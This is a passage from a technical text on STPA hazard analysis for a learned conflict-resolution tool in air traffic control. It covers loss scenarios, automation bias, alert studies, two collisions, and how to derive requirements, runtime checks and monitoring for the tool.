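Some hazards arise from two decisions that would each be safe alone. Suppose B is still in a neighbouring sector, under a different air traffic controller, and FL340 is free. Moving either aircraft down to FL340 would resolve the conflict. If both air traffic controllers act, A and B both descend to FL340 and lose separation there.

| | B stays at FL350 | B descends to FL340 |
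|---|---|---|
| A stays at FL350 | Loss of separation | Safe |
| A descends to FL340 | Safe | Loss of separation |

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) extends STPA to search for such cases, which it calls unsafe combinations of control actions. The analyst lists every combination of actions that a team of controllers can provide or not provide, and looks for contexts in which each combination leads to a hazard. Two controllers with two possible actions each have 2⁴, or 16, combinations. A separate eight-row table covers the order in which the two controllers start and end their actions.

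Ordinary STPA can express the same problem with the unsafe control action "clears A to FL340 while B also has clearance to that level", but only if the analyst thinks of that context. The list of combinations always includes the rows where both controllers act and those where neither does.

The Lake Constance collision of 2002 involved a dangerous combination of instructions. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes software that checks radio exchanges against official procedures, and replays the accident. At 21:34:56, the collision avoidance system issued a climb advisory to the crew of a Tupolev that was descending on the air traffic controller's instruction. Seven seconds later, the controller repeated the instruction to descend. The software also flags that the crew never reported the climb advisory, so the controller had not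 heard about it from them.

In a doctoral thesis at MIT, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), Kopeikin developed the approach into STPA-Teaming, a method for finding gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Kopeikin applied it to crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but it is one case studied by the method's own developer, and a second analysis may find something new whatever method it uses.

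The main drawback is the number of combinations, which doubles with each additional action that a controller can provide or not provide. Three controllers with three actions each have 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Kopeikin's algorithm groups combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the search, but somebody still has to judge which of them are unsafe and in what context.

The method suits the two air traffic controllers better than the conflict tool and its user, because each air traffic controller can move an aircraft, while the tool can only propose a move. So for one tool and one person, the four combinations of sound or unsound advice, followed or not followed, are usually enough. Kopeikin and colleagues also list nine features of collaboration between controllers. One of them, cognitive alignment, concerns whether the controllers' process models agree. It applies to the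 tool and its user too, because their process models can differ about C's clearance.

The longer list is worthwhile when several tools or sectors can affect the same traffic. If each sector has its own copy of the conflict tool, one copy may propose that A descend while the other proposes that B descend. The analyst then has to check the combinations of two proposals and two clearances, which again makes 16 rows.

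## Tracing how bad advice becomes a bad clearance

Loss scenarios explain why a UCA such as "the tool proposes FL340 for A while C is at that level" would occur and why anyone would act on the proposal. Leveson and Thomas divide them into those that explain a UCA and those that explain how a sound control action goes wrong before it takes effect.

### Working backwards and working forwards

For the first kind, the analyst starts from a UCA and works backwards to its possible causes. In one UCA, the air traffic controller clears A to FL340 while C is in A's path at that level. The unit's procedures may not require a check of the level, which is a flaw in the control algorithm. The tool may have proposed the descent, which is an unsafe input from another controller. Or the air traffic controller may believe that C has left FL340, which is a flaw in the process model. Hardware may also fail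 physically, for example by losing power.

A scenario that includes a false belief must also explain what caused that belief. Leveson and Thomas give a scenario in which an aircraft's automatic brakes stay off after landing because no touchdown signal arrives. They mark it as unfinished, then complete it by adding reasons for the missing signal, such as wheels sliding on a wet runway or a crosswind producing conflicting readings.

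For the second kind, the analyst starts from a correct control action and follows it forwards. The air traffic controller gives aircraft A the right clearance, but another transmission blocks it, or the crew hears it and cannot comply. An aircraft may also move without a clearance, as when its crew answers a call meant for an aircraft with a similar call sign.

The most common mistake, according to Leveson and Thomas, is to list single factors instead of scenarios. "Complacency", "old training data" and "high workload" are factors. Listing them hides how they combine and turns STPA into a search for individual failures. A complete scenario describes the actual traffic, how the tool represented it, what the controller believed about it, the reasons for both, and how the aircraft came too close.

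### The air traffic controller on the tool's control path

If the analyst has drawn the tool as a controller, its proposal passes through the panel, the air traffic controller, the radio and the crew before aircraft A moves. All of these make up the tool's control path, so a sound proposal can fail at the person as well as at the equipment. Leveson and Thomas's list of control-path faults fits surprisingly well:

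| Fault on the control path | What happens to a sound "A descend to FL340" |
|---|---|
| Sent but not received | The panel shows the proposal, but the air traffic controller is watching another part of the sector and does not notice it |
| Received, but no response | The air traffic controller reads it, answers a call and forgets it |
| Response does not reach the aircraft | The air traffic controller speaks the clearance, but another transmission blocks it |
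| Received wrongly | The air traffic controller misreads FL340 as FL330 |
| Received correctly, but the response is inadequate | The air traffic controller prefers FL330 and clears A to it, although another aircraft is cruising there |
| Right response, wrong recipient | A crew with a similar call sign descends |
| Nothing sent, but a response occurs | The tool has withdrawn the proposal, and the air traffic controller gives the clearance from memory |

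In the fifth row, the air traffic controller accepts the proposal but alters it. This isn't necessarily a malfunction, as it would be if an actuator changed a command, because an air traffic controller who changes FL340 to FL330 may be improving the proposal. The change belongs in a loss scenario only if it leads to a hazard.

Most of these rows also explain a UCA of the air traffic controller. For example, a controller who doesn't notice the proposal may fail to clear A while A and B are heading for a loss of separation. This is a scenario of the second kind for the tool and of the first kind for the controller, so the analyst should write it once and link it to both.

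Examining the tool's side is still useful because it leads the analyst to ask what the tool does when its proposal has no effect. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in which a control algorithm assumes that its earlier commands worked, especially where no feedback would show otherwise. Suppose the conflict tool shows "A descend to FL340" and then treats A as having left FL350. It may then propose FL350 for another aircraft. If nobody has acted on the first proposal, following the second would send that aircraft towards A.

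### A model that has gone stale

The first complete scenario explains a version of T-2, the UCA in which the tool proposes an occupied level.

For years, air traffic controllers turned westbound aircraft north at a certain waypoint to keep them out of a military training area, although their flight plans went straight on. The tool's model learned from these aircraft's tracks that westbound aircraft turn there. Last month the military area closed, and aircraft now fly straight on. C is at FL340, 100 nautical miles ahead of A and flying towards it. C will reach the waypoint in four minutes. The tool has C's correct position, level and flight plan, but it predicts that C will turn north. It therefore treats FL340 as free and proposes it for A. C is still in the neighbouring sector, and the air traffic controller checks only the traffic close to A before giving the clearance. A and C fly towards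 each other at FL340 and lose separation 380 seconds after the proposal appeared.

No sensor failed, and every input was correct. The air traffic controller knew that the military area had closed, but had no reason to suspect that the tool's prediction still included the turn. The tool would correct its prediction very late. C passes the old turning point 140 seconds before it loses separation with A, and a change of level takes 140 seconds, so any delay in recognising that C has not turned would leave too little time for that manoeuvre.

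Where the fault lies depends on the tool's design. In a tool that predicts the traffic and then ranks manoeuvres, the expected turn is part of the process model. In a learned policy, the same history shapes the rule that maps traffic to a clearance, which matches what Leveson and Thomas call a control algorithm that becomes inadequate over time. The analyst can ask why nobody updated the model without settling this first. Here, the airspace designers told the air traffic controllers and the airlines about the change but not the developer, and the finished control structure has no arrow from the designers to the developer.

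Traffic patterns with few or no examples in the training data can cause a similar error. Thunderstorms, for example, may push aircraft off their usual routes. These errors are harder to discover than those of a stale model. A stale model is wrong about every westbound aircraft at that waypoint, so comparing predicted and actual tracks would reveal the problem within days. An unusual storm may cause a single bad proposal, at a time when the air traffic controller is also unusually busy.

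People can sometimes diagnose such errors if the tool shows what its advice is based on. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers thought aloud while they watched two software agents control a simulated sector. The display showed which other aircraft each agent treated as relevant. The air traffic controllers judged one agent too cautious because it treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk, though the gap was closing at only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes. That agent's mistake was to include too much, whereas in the stale-model scenario the display would omit C, and people may find a missing aircraft harder to spot than an unnecessary one.

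### One error in two places

In the second scenario, the air traffic controller checks the proposal properly and the check fails.

C descends from FL360 to FL340 in the neighbouring sector, but a fault in the surveillance processing system leaves C's displayed level at FL360. The radar display and the tool both take their tracks from this system. The tool finds FL340 free and proposes it for A. The air traffic controller checks the radar display for traffic at FL340, sees none and gives the clearance. A descends into C's path.

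When the tool and the air traffic controller rely on the same surveillance data, their agreement makes both look more reliable, but it isn't independent confirmation. Suppose each misses an occupied level once in 100 cases. If their errors are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 cases. If a surveillance fault also causes both to miss it once in 1,000 cases, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000, and about 10 of those failures come from the shared fault.

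The analyst should therefore look for any source that could contradict the display. The neighbouring air traffic controller knows about C's descent and might mention it by telephone. C's crew will report its level on first contact, but that may come too late. The collision avoidance equipment on board A gets C's altitude directly from C's transponder, so it would probably prevent a collision, though not the loss of separation. Leveson and Thomas extend this search to deliberate interference. Somebody who injected a false track into the surveillance system would corrupt both the display and the tool's input.

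A tool can also share a person's error because it learned from that person. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, explored whether controllers more readily accept automation that suits their own way of solving problems. People reject advice partly because its style doesn't match their own. De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, suggests that controllers might more readily accept automation that performs tasks as they do.

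This is a good reason to match a tool to its users, but it doesn't make the advice safer. Suppose an air traffic controller tends to overlook aircraft that are about to enter from the next sector. A tool trained on that controller's clearances may learn to disregard those aircraft too, and its proposals will look right to the one person who has to check them. A higher acceptance rate would then mean that the controller was catching fewer of the tool's mistakes.

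### Acceptance that has become a habit

The third scenario explains why an air traffic controller clears A to FL340 while C has clearance to the same level.

Over six months, the tactical air traffic controller has accepted 1,000 of the tool's proposals, all of them sound. At first, he or she spent 45 seconds assessing each one and checked the flight plans. Then the unit raised the sector's limit from 12 aircraft to 16 because the tool was available, and the air traffic controller began only glancing at the aircraft nearest A. One afternoon, the planner agrees by telephone that C may enter the sector at FL340, but nobody enters the agreement into the system. C is still descending from FL360 when the tool proposes FL340 for A, and the tactical air traffic controller reads the proposal out as a clearance without asking the planner.

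The scenario also requires the higher traffic limit, the telephone call and the missing entry, so "overreliance" would be a poor summary. If any one of those three conditions had been absent, A might have stayed at FL350.

A run of 1,000 sound proposals is weaker evidence than it seems, although the air traffic controller's confidence is understandable. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its probability is roughly 3/*n*, so the run is compatible with up to 3 unsound proposals in every 1,000. At that rate, a unit that accepts 300 proposals a day would receive an unsound one almost daily. Skipping the check also has no visible consequence as long as the proposals are sound, so nothing corrects the habit.

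Many needless alerts can produce the opposite habit, and one person can have both, trusting the tool's proposals while disregarding its alerts.

### Extending STPA for human controllers

An analyst who knows that the air traffic controller stopped checking still has to explain why. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, argued that STPA could benefit from more guidance on how people contribute to accidents. His doctoral thesis at MIT proposes an extension called STPA-RC, which examines a controller in five stages. The habit scenario could go wrong at each of them:

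| Stage | Possible cause in the habit scenario |
|---|---|
| Information availability | No screen shows the level that the planner agreed by telephone |
| Detection | The air traffic controller does not notice that C has started to descend |
| Process model | The air traffic controller believes that the tool knows about every agreed level |
| Control algorithm | A glance has replaced the search for a free level |
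| Action generation | The air traffic controller speaks the clearance before the planner can object |

STPA-RC also covers factors outside the controller, which Montes divides into human engineering considerations, such as display design, and organisational influences. The higher traffic limit is an organisational influence. Analysts who left it out could recommend only more care, without addressing the pressure that shortened the check.

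The five stages are a checklist, and people don't necessarily go through them in order. De Rooij drew flowcharts of how air traffic controllers at Maastricht detect and resolve conflicts, but the paths through the flowcharts were difficult to measure because experts often take shortcuts and do several things at once. A controller may decide to accept a proposal before they finish reading it.

The process model of a person who uses a tool includes beliefs about the tool itself. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider beliefs about modes, capabilities, earlier actions and future behaviour, among others. Each of these suggests a way to be wrong about the conflict tool:

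| Subject of the belief | What the air traffic controller believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | The panel shows every conflict up to eight minutes ahead | An engineer has limited it to the next two minutes |
| Capability | The tool takes spoken clearances into account | It has no record of them |
| Earlier action | The tool compared A's descent with C's path | C's track was missing from its data |
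| Future behaviour | The tool will withdraw the proposal if FL340 fills up | The proposal stays until somebody dismisses it |

Findings about specific beliefs are more useful than a general finding that people trusted the tool too much or too little, and air traffic controllers seem to hold similarly specific beliefs about their present equipment. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic control, found that controllers' tools are not always dependable but that the work is still safe. Controllers know where each tool is unreliable and how to work around it, which they learn from daily use and from colleagues on the same watch.

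That finding supports the use of imperfect learned tools, as *Trustworthy AI* concludes. But such knowledge takes time to build, and a new version of a learned model can have different weak spots. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) found that air traffic controllers continuously reassess colleagues, institutions and tools, and recommends training in the strengths and limitations of AI agents. Some of that training would be out of date after an update.

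### Experiments with imperfect aids

The habit scenario depends on people becoming worse at catching a good tool's errors as they use it. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested this with experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers. They used a conflict decision aid in a simulation of Free Flight, a concept in which pilots take on some of the decisions that air traffic controllers make today. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved performance and reduced mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and the air traffic controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

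This is direct evidence from professionals that an aid can make the person who is supposed to check it worse at checking. But the evidence comes from a particular conflict, so it does not give a general rate at which people miss a tool's errors.

Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, looked at what happens when one tool helps people to catch the errors of another. Their 192 participants controlled simulated traffic with one or both of two aids. The first highlighted conflicts and near misses and left people to resolve the conflicts. The second resolved conflicts itself. The automation failed once for each participant, and the researchers compared how many people missed the failure:

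| Aids provided | What failed | Missed failures, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution only | Resolution | – |
| Highlighting and resolution | Resolution only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlighting and resolution | Both | 15 percentage points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points more |

When the highlighting kept working, participants also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had only the resolution aid. When the highlighting failed, they did worse, and Bowden and colleagues concluded that people had relied too heavily on it to direct their attention.

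The conflict tool in the running example provides both functions, since it identifies A and B and proposes a resolution. If both come from a single model, they may well fail together, as in the third row. An alert from separate software would be a better check on the proposal. The percentages do not apply to the conflict tool, because Bowden and colleagues' resolution aid acted on its own, while the conflict tool needs a person to speak the clearance.

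People do not accept everything a computer suggests, either. In an exploratory experiment by de Rooij, professional air traffic controllers at Maastricht could choose which flights to hand over to automation, and they mostly ignored the software's suggestions. Deciding who handles a flight is less urgent than resolving a conflict, so they lost little by ignoring them. Still, the result counts against any scenario in which controllers accept advice automatically. The analyst has to explain how the habit of accepting it arose in a particular unit with a particular tool.

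Laboratory studies are poorly suited to observing such habits. The participants are often students; *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* tested 204 undergraduates. The sessions are short. In the en-route simulation described in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, participants spent eight minutes with a high level of automation, eight with tools like today's and eight with high automation that malfunctioned. The sector held more than fifteen aircraft on average, with up to three conflicts at once. Such a design can show how people cope with a sudden failure in heavy traffic, but not how their checking changes after six months of sound advice.

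In these experiments, the researchers decide when the automation fails, but a learned tool's errors depend on what its training data lacked, so they may cluster in storms or after a route change. Suppose a trial finds that air traffic controllers catch 90% of unsound proposals, and the tool produces 20 unsound proposals in every 10,000. At that catch rate, 2 would be expected to get through. But if half of the 20 occur in storms, when air traffic controllers catch only 50%, then 6 get through, 5 of them in storms. Conversely, the developers of the SafeOPS go-around predictor measured how many go-arounds a learned model misses, but those figures do not show how air traffic controllers would behave while using it.

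### False alerts in daily operation

Air traffic controllers have used alerting software for decades, so there are records of how they respond to it at work. Some aircraft collisions have been blamed on the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore true alerts or respond late because so many earlier alerts were false. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in radar tracks and system data for 495 en-route conflict alerts. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

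Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones or that controllers at those centres responded later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) reached the same conclusion in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, using 497 alerts at five facilities. But their numbers are so close to the other study's that this is probably an earlier count of the same data.

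This is good evidence against assuming that false alerts always make people careless. It also suggests that these air traffic controllers stayed careful because they were finding conflicts themselves and could tell which alerts mattered. The exception was when conflicts were difficult to visualise. The controllers then relied more on the system to find conflicts but acted less often on its alerts. A tool that predicts conflicts eight minutes ahead may report many that nobody has looked for yet, so its users would have less knowledge of their own to compare with its alerts.

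The rate of false alerts may matter too. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts issued over 11 months by a system in West African upper airspace. Experts judged 313 of them false, so the system produced about 29 alerts a month and one true alert every five or six months. In Wickens and colleagues' data, the share of false alerts never rose above 58%, so their result gives little assurance about a system like this.

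Published nuisance-alert rates also depend on what researchers count. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai's *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008) puts nuisance conflict alerts at 62% en route and 44% around airports. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives 81 to 87% in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The NTSB's range is probably higher because it includes alerts that arrived after someone had already acted. The NTSB cites an analysis of 607 alerts in which 44% of those around airports received no response. When air traffic controllers did act, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. Adding 67% of the remaining 56% to the 44% gives about 82%, and the same calculation for en-route alerts, starting from 62%, gives about 87%.

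An alert that comes after the air traffic controller has acted is useless, but it isn't false. An analyst who writes "many false alerts" into a scenario should therefore specify whether the alerts are false or late, because people come to see the tool as wrong in the first case and slow in the second.

### The conflict alert before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The airport's tower had a conventional conflict alert, with no learned model, and it worked. The NTSB's report allows a reconstruction of how people responded to it:

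| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | The air traffic controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot reported it in sight and asked to maintain visual separation |
| 26 seconds | The conflict alert sounded and appeared on the radar display |
| About 20 seconds | The air traffic controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight |
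| 17 seconds | The air traffic controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a crew member pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked much of the message |
| About 1 second | The jet's crew detected the helicopter |

Alerts were common at this tower. Their tones were audible during 18 of the air traffic controllers' radio transmissions in the half hour before the accident, and staff said they often received alerts for aircraft that were not in conflict. The NTSB warns that frequent nuisance alerts may desensitise people. But the air traffic controller responded to this alert within about six seconds, including the time spent finishing an exchange with another helicopter, so a scenario in which the controller ignored the alert would not fit the facts.

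The air traffic controller responded inadequately, asking the helicopter crew a question instead of issuing a safety alert. The NTSB concluded that a standard alert, with the other aircraft's position and a definite instruction, could have allowed either crew to avert the collision. The controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes at the time, and asking a question took less mental effort than composing an alert. The controller also expected the helicopter to keep clear because its crew had said they would.

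The alert did little to correct that expectation. The system used three algorithms to detect conflicts but displayed all alerts the same way, so the controller had to work out how serious this conflict was. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make alerts reflect the severity of the conflict.

Both kinds of loss scenario occur within these 26 seconds. The missing safety alert was a necessary control action that nobody gave, and the instruction to pass behind the jet was one that did not get through. An analysis that stopped at the air traffic controller's decision would leave out the blocked transmission and the feedback that followed, in which the instructor pilot again reported an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation. The air traffic controller approved it, although the helicopter's crew was unaware of the impending collision.

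## Setting requirements and checking the analysis

A loss scenario helps a developer or a manager only if it leads to a requirement that somebody can meet. Many of these requirements are inverted UCAs, which Leveson and Thomas call controller constraints. For example, their braking UCA becomes "the automatic brakes must not engage during a normal takeoff".

The conflict tool's UCAs are just as easy to invert into constraints, but the analyst still has to check that somebody can meet each constraint and that meeting it doesn't cause another UCA.

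### Turning unsafe control actions into constraints

One of the tool's UCAs is that it first shows "A descend to FL340" less than 140 seconds before A and B lose separation. Directly inverting this UCA gives the requirement that the tool must not first show the proposal that late. But if B turns unexpectedly and creates the conflict with only 120 seconds left, the tool can meet this requirement only by showing nothing, which is also a UCA during a conflict. Harkleroad and colleagues warn that a requirement that prevents a hazard in one scenario may cause one in another, and that resolving such conflicts does not appear to be a formal part of STPA.

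A better constraint is that when less than 140 seconds are left, the tool must not show a new proposal for this descent without a warning that the proposal is late. The warning should read something like "too late for a normal descent", so that the air traffic controller knows to look for a turn or a faster descent. The analyst should also add "without a warning" to the UCA so that it still matches the constraint.

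The constraint for the stale proposal needs a time limit. "The tool must withdraw the proposal once C has clearance to FL340" would allow a delay of several minutes. The time budget suggests a limit of 15 seconds, because an air traffic controller takes about that long to clear C to FL340 and hear the read-back, and cannot clear A on the same frequency meanwhile. If the proposal disappears within those 15 seconds, the air traffic controller cannot read it from the panel after clearing C. Several people have to share the 15 seconds:

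| Who | What they have to achieve |
|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | Enter C's new level within 10 seconds of starting to speak |
| Engineers who run the data systems | Deliver the entry to the tool within 2 seconds |
| Developer of the tool | Make the tool withdraw the proposal within 2 seconds of receiving the entry |
| Developer of the display | Make the text disappear within 1 second of the withdrawal |

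In the running example, the design has no way to enter spoken clearances, so nobody can meet this constraint yet. Assigning it to "the tool" would hide the problem. The limit also fails if an air traffic controller in the next sector clears C on another frequency, because someone could be clearing A at the same time. In that case, the neighbouring controller would have to enter the level and wait for the proposal to disappear before speaking.

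Other constraints belong to other people:

| Problem | Constraint | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool shows nothing during a conflict | Show a proposal, or a message that no level is available | Developer of the tool |
| The panel freezes | Show within 5 seconds that the panel has stopped updating | Developer of the display |
| A descends into C's path | Do not clear A to a level that another aircraft in its path occupies or has clearance to use | Air traffic controller |
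| A route changes and the model still predicts the old one | Retest the model before the change takes effect | Service provider, which announces the change, and developer, which runs the test |
| The tool stops in heavy traffic | Reduce the sector to 12 aircraft | Supervisor and traffic managers |

More than one person can often prevent the same scenario. Harkleroad and colleagues reproduce a US Department of Defense ranking for choosing between remedies. The best is a design that eliminates the hazard, followed by a design that reduces the risk, then engineered safeguards, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. By this ranking, automatically withdrawing a stale proposal is better than a flashing warning, which is better than an instruction to check the level.

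One remedy may also address several scenarios, as the read-back of clearances does today. A way to enter agreed levels would help with both the stale proposal and the planner's unrecorded telephone agreement, so it may be worth adding even if neither scenario justifies it alone.

### When a person can verify the advice

The requirement "The air traffic controller shall verify the advice" does not specify what to check, and it works only if the controller has independent information and enough time. It is tempting to write because it requires nothing of the developer.

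An experiment by Wiegmann shows why information about an aid's accuracy matters. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (Zingale and Woroch, 2019) reports that participants used an aid that was right on 80% of trials, but were not told its accuracy. Those who accepted about 95% of its recommendations performed better than those who accepted about 82%, a rate close to the aid's accuracy.

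If 80% of recommendations are right and people choose at random which to reject, those who accept 82% will be right in 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 69%, of cases. Those who accept 95% will be right in 77%. Telling people to be more sceptical can therefore make their decisions worse if they cannot tell good advice from bad.

To test for independent information, the analyst can create three faults in a simulator:

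- C is missing from the tool's data but appears on the radar display.
- C is missing from the surveillance data that both of them use.
- C has clearance to FL340 from the next sector, but nobody has entered it.

If air traffic controllers catch only the first fault, they can check the tool's reasoning but not its data. A realistic requirement would then be "Before clearing A to FL340, check the radar display for aircraft at that level or passing through it". The other two faults need a different remedy, such as a second data source or a rule that the planner enters every agreed level.

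The test for time must allow for a rejected proposal. The 140-second limit allows 45 seconds to assess the proposal and 95 seconds to carry it out. If the proposal is bad and finding another manoeuvre takes 60 seconds, the controller needs 200 seconds in all. Between 200 and 140 seconds before the loss of separation, the controller has time to check and accept the proposal, but not to reject it, find another manoeuvre and carry that out. A unit that relies on controllers to reject bad proposals should therefore set the late warning at 200 seconds.

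The analyst should base these limits on slow responses instead of average ones. If the average response takes 45 seconds but one person in twenty takes longer than 90, using 90 seconds raises the two limits to 185 and 245 seconds.

### Testing detection with wrong advice

The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) is a good example of how hard it is to establish whether people catch errors. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) used it in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* to illustrate a method from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for assessing AI-based systems. ISA suggests a landing and take-off order for aircraft at a single-runway airport. A learned model predicts when each arriving aircraft will land, and conventional optimisation software works out the order. Its developers built a prototype for Alicante Airport in Spain and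 tried it in a tower simulator, but it has not gone into operation.

When ISA changes the order, the affected entries on the display blink for ten seconds. If the air traffic controller does nothing, the blinking stops and the new order stays. In one of Stroeve and colleagues' scenarios, an air traffic controller is distracted while the entries are blinking, misses the change and later clears an aircraft for take-off because the display puts it first. By then another aircraft is about to land and has to break off its approach.

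Zingale and Woroch cite a finding that people who miss a change on a display for more than ten seconds are unlikely ever to detect it. ISA stops marking a change at about that point, when someone who has missed it most needs the mark. Requiring the air traffic controller to verify ISA's advice would not help if the controller doesn't know that the advice has changed. It would be better to require the display to mark the change until the controller responds.

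In the eight simulator sessions, tower air traffic controllers found ISA useful for spotting possible conflicts early. Stroeve and colleagues were still unsure whether people would detect ISA's sequencing errors, and proposed inserting wrong advice into later simulations to measure this.

Such a test needs many trials. Suppose each of eight sessions contains one wrong proposal and the air traffic controllers catch all eight. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the catch rate is at least 69%. Showing a rate of at least 90% takes 29 wrong proposals with no misses, or 46 with one miss. Putting several wrong proposals in each session would require fewer sessions, but it would also make participants suspicious and raise the catch rate above its level at work. The simulation already took the most effort of any part of the ISA assessment, at roughly 90 days for eight people, compared with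 one day for seven people for the HAZOP.

The trials should also include busy traffic. Zingale and Woroch describe a study in which novices rerouted simulated flights with a tool's help. An unreliable tool did little harm when workload was low, but performance was worst when workload was high and the tool was unreliable. Under high workload, participants who had learned when the tool was less reliable did better than those who had not. The participants had no air traffic experience and the task was simple, so the size of the effect may be different for professionals. The study is still a good reason not to accept a catch rate measured only in quiet traffic.

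### What changes for a learned tool

A learned model will probably break a constraint occasionally, and testing can establish only how often. The analyst can keep the strict constraint for the whole tool and set a measurable limit on how often the model inside it breaks that constraint. Weakening the constraint to "should rarely propose an occupied level" would be a mistake, because each such proposal is just as dangerous when they are rare.

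**Performance limits.** A limit needs a rate, a type of traffic and a level of confidence. For example, the developer might have to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 proposals are unsound when the sector holds more than 12 aircraft. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes about 30,000 proposals with none unsound. At 300 proposals a day, that would take 100 days, and the count would restart with each new model version. Replaying recorded traffic is much faster, but the recordings will not include routes that open next year.

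Zingale and Woroch recommend that a tool give advice if it is at least 70% reliable, since research suggests that such tools can be better than none. That figure concerns usefulness and is far too low as a safety limit for the conflict tool. If 30% of 300 daily proposals were unsound and air traffic controllers caught 90% of those, controllers would still issue nine unsound clearances a day.

The test data should come from the place where people will use the tool. ISA's developers trained its arrival-time model on about 1,000 hours of simulator exercises, with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures. Stroeve and colleagues doubted that it would work across the variety of real operations and proposed testing it on real data, including abnormal winds and military aircraft. They also proposed simulating the whole runway operation many times, with random variations in people's responses,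 to estimate how often an aircraft would enter the runway when it shouldn't, but the prototype was not mature enough for them to do this.

Their framework can also be used to derive limits. If an assessment assumes a certain failure rate for a radio link and finds the overall risk acceptable, that rate becomes the maximum for the real link. The same should apply to people. If the safety case for the conflict tool assumes that controllers catch 90% of unsound proposals, the unit has to measure the actual rate and act if it falls below 90%.

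**Runtime checks.** Separate software can check each proposal before it reaches the panel. In the stale-model scenario, the model predicted that C would turn north, although C's flight plan continued straight ahead. A simple rule could project C along both its flight plan and its usual route, and block the proposal if either one leads into A's path. If the model proposes 20 unsound descents in 10,000 and the check blocks 19, one still reaches the panel. The check would also block some good proposals. Whenever it blocks a proposal, the panel should show the conflict and a message that no checked proposal is available. The check cannot catch errors in surveillance data that it shares with the model.

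**Monitoring.** The number of blocked proposals is a good warning sign because the unit can count them without waiting for an incident. With 2,100 proposals a week and 19 correct blocks per 10,000 proposals, the unit would expect about four such blocks a week. Ten or more in a week would occur by chance less than once in 90 weeks, so ten is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. The requirement must name who counts the blocks and who can withdraw the model. Stroeve and colleagues found that ISA had neither a defined method for monitoring risks in operation nor defined responsibilities for its developers.

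Their framework excludes systems that keep learning during operation because they have no stable version to assess. For the conflict tool, the simplest solution is to keep the model fixed between approved releases. A system that retrains itself would need a way to detect and reverse harmful changes before they reached the panel.

**Fallback.** When the tool fails, everyone who relies on it has to know at once. Zingale and Woroch recommend conspicuous notices, such as a flashing red "No Data", and training exercises in which the tool fails. Stroeve and colleagues say that air traffic controllers should sometimes work without ISA to keep their skills.

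The fallback also has to cover the time it takes to reduce traffic. Suppose the unit allows 12 aircraft in the sector without the learned tool, and the tool stops when there are 16. If each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross the sector, one leaves every 45 seconds on average, so getting down to 12 takes three minutes even if no more enter. During that time the air traffic controller has more traffic than the limit allows, so a separate conventional conflict alert should keep working when the learned tool stops.

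### What the Lincoln Laboratory review found

Harkleroad and colleagues assessed STPA for the FAA at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in 2013 and found, among other problems, that constraints can look precise without having a good basis. They recommended STPA as an additional method for the early development of new concepts, but not as a replacement for the FAA's existing safety process, which requires likelihood estimates that STPA does not produce.

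Harkleroad and colleagues found that people who know the operation have to review the results. The analysts in their case study were experts in STPA but not in air traffic control, and they had only occasional access to specialists. They missed a scenario in which speed advisories or outdated symbols cover other information on the display. A general requirement that the new system "must not interfere" with existing systems included this scenario in principle, but was probably too vague to make a designer look for it. Harkleroad and colleagues recommended full-time support from specialists, and said that specialists should review the requirements before software developers receive them.

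The reviewers wanted to trace each UCA forwards to its requirements and each requirement back to its UCA. Some requirements could not be traced back. One set a precise accuracy for aircraft position broadcasts, but the reviewers could not tell where the numbers came from or whether the tool needed them. Another came from earlier requirements for TCAS. The labels made tracing harder, because the numbering skipped an entry and did not show which UCAs belonged together. The reviewers recommended numbering each item after the one it came from, so that scenario 2.1 comes from UCA 2 and requirement 2.1.3 comes from scenario 2.1. They also noted that STPA does not separate requirements that a new tool creates from those that already applied without it.

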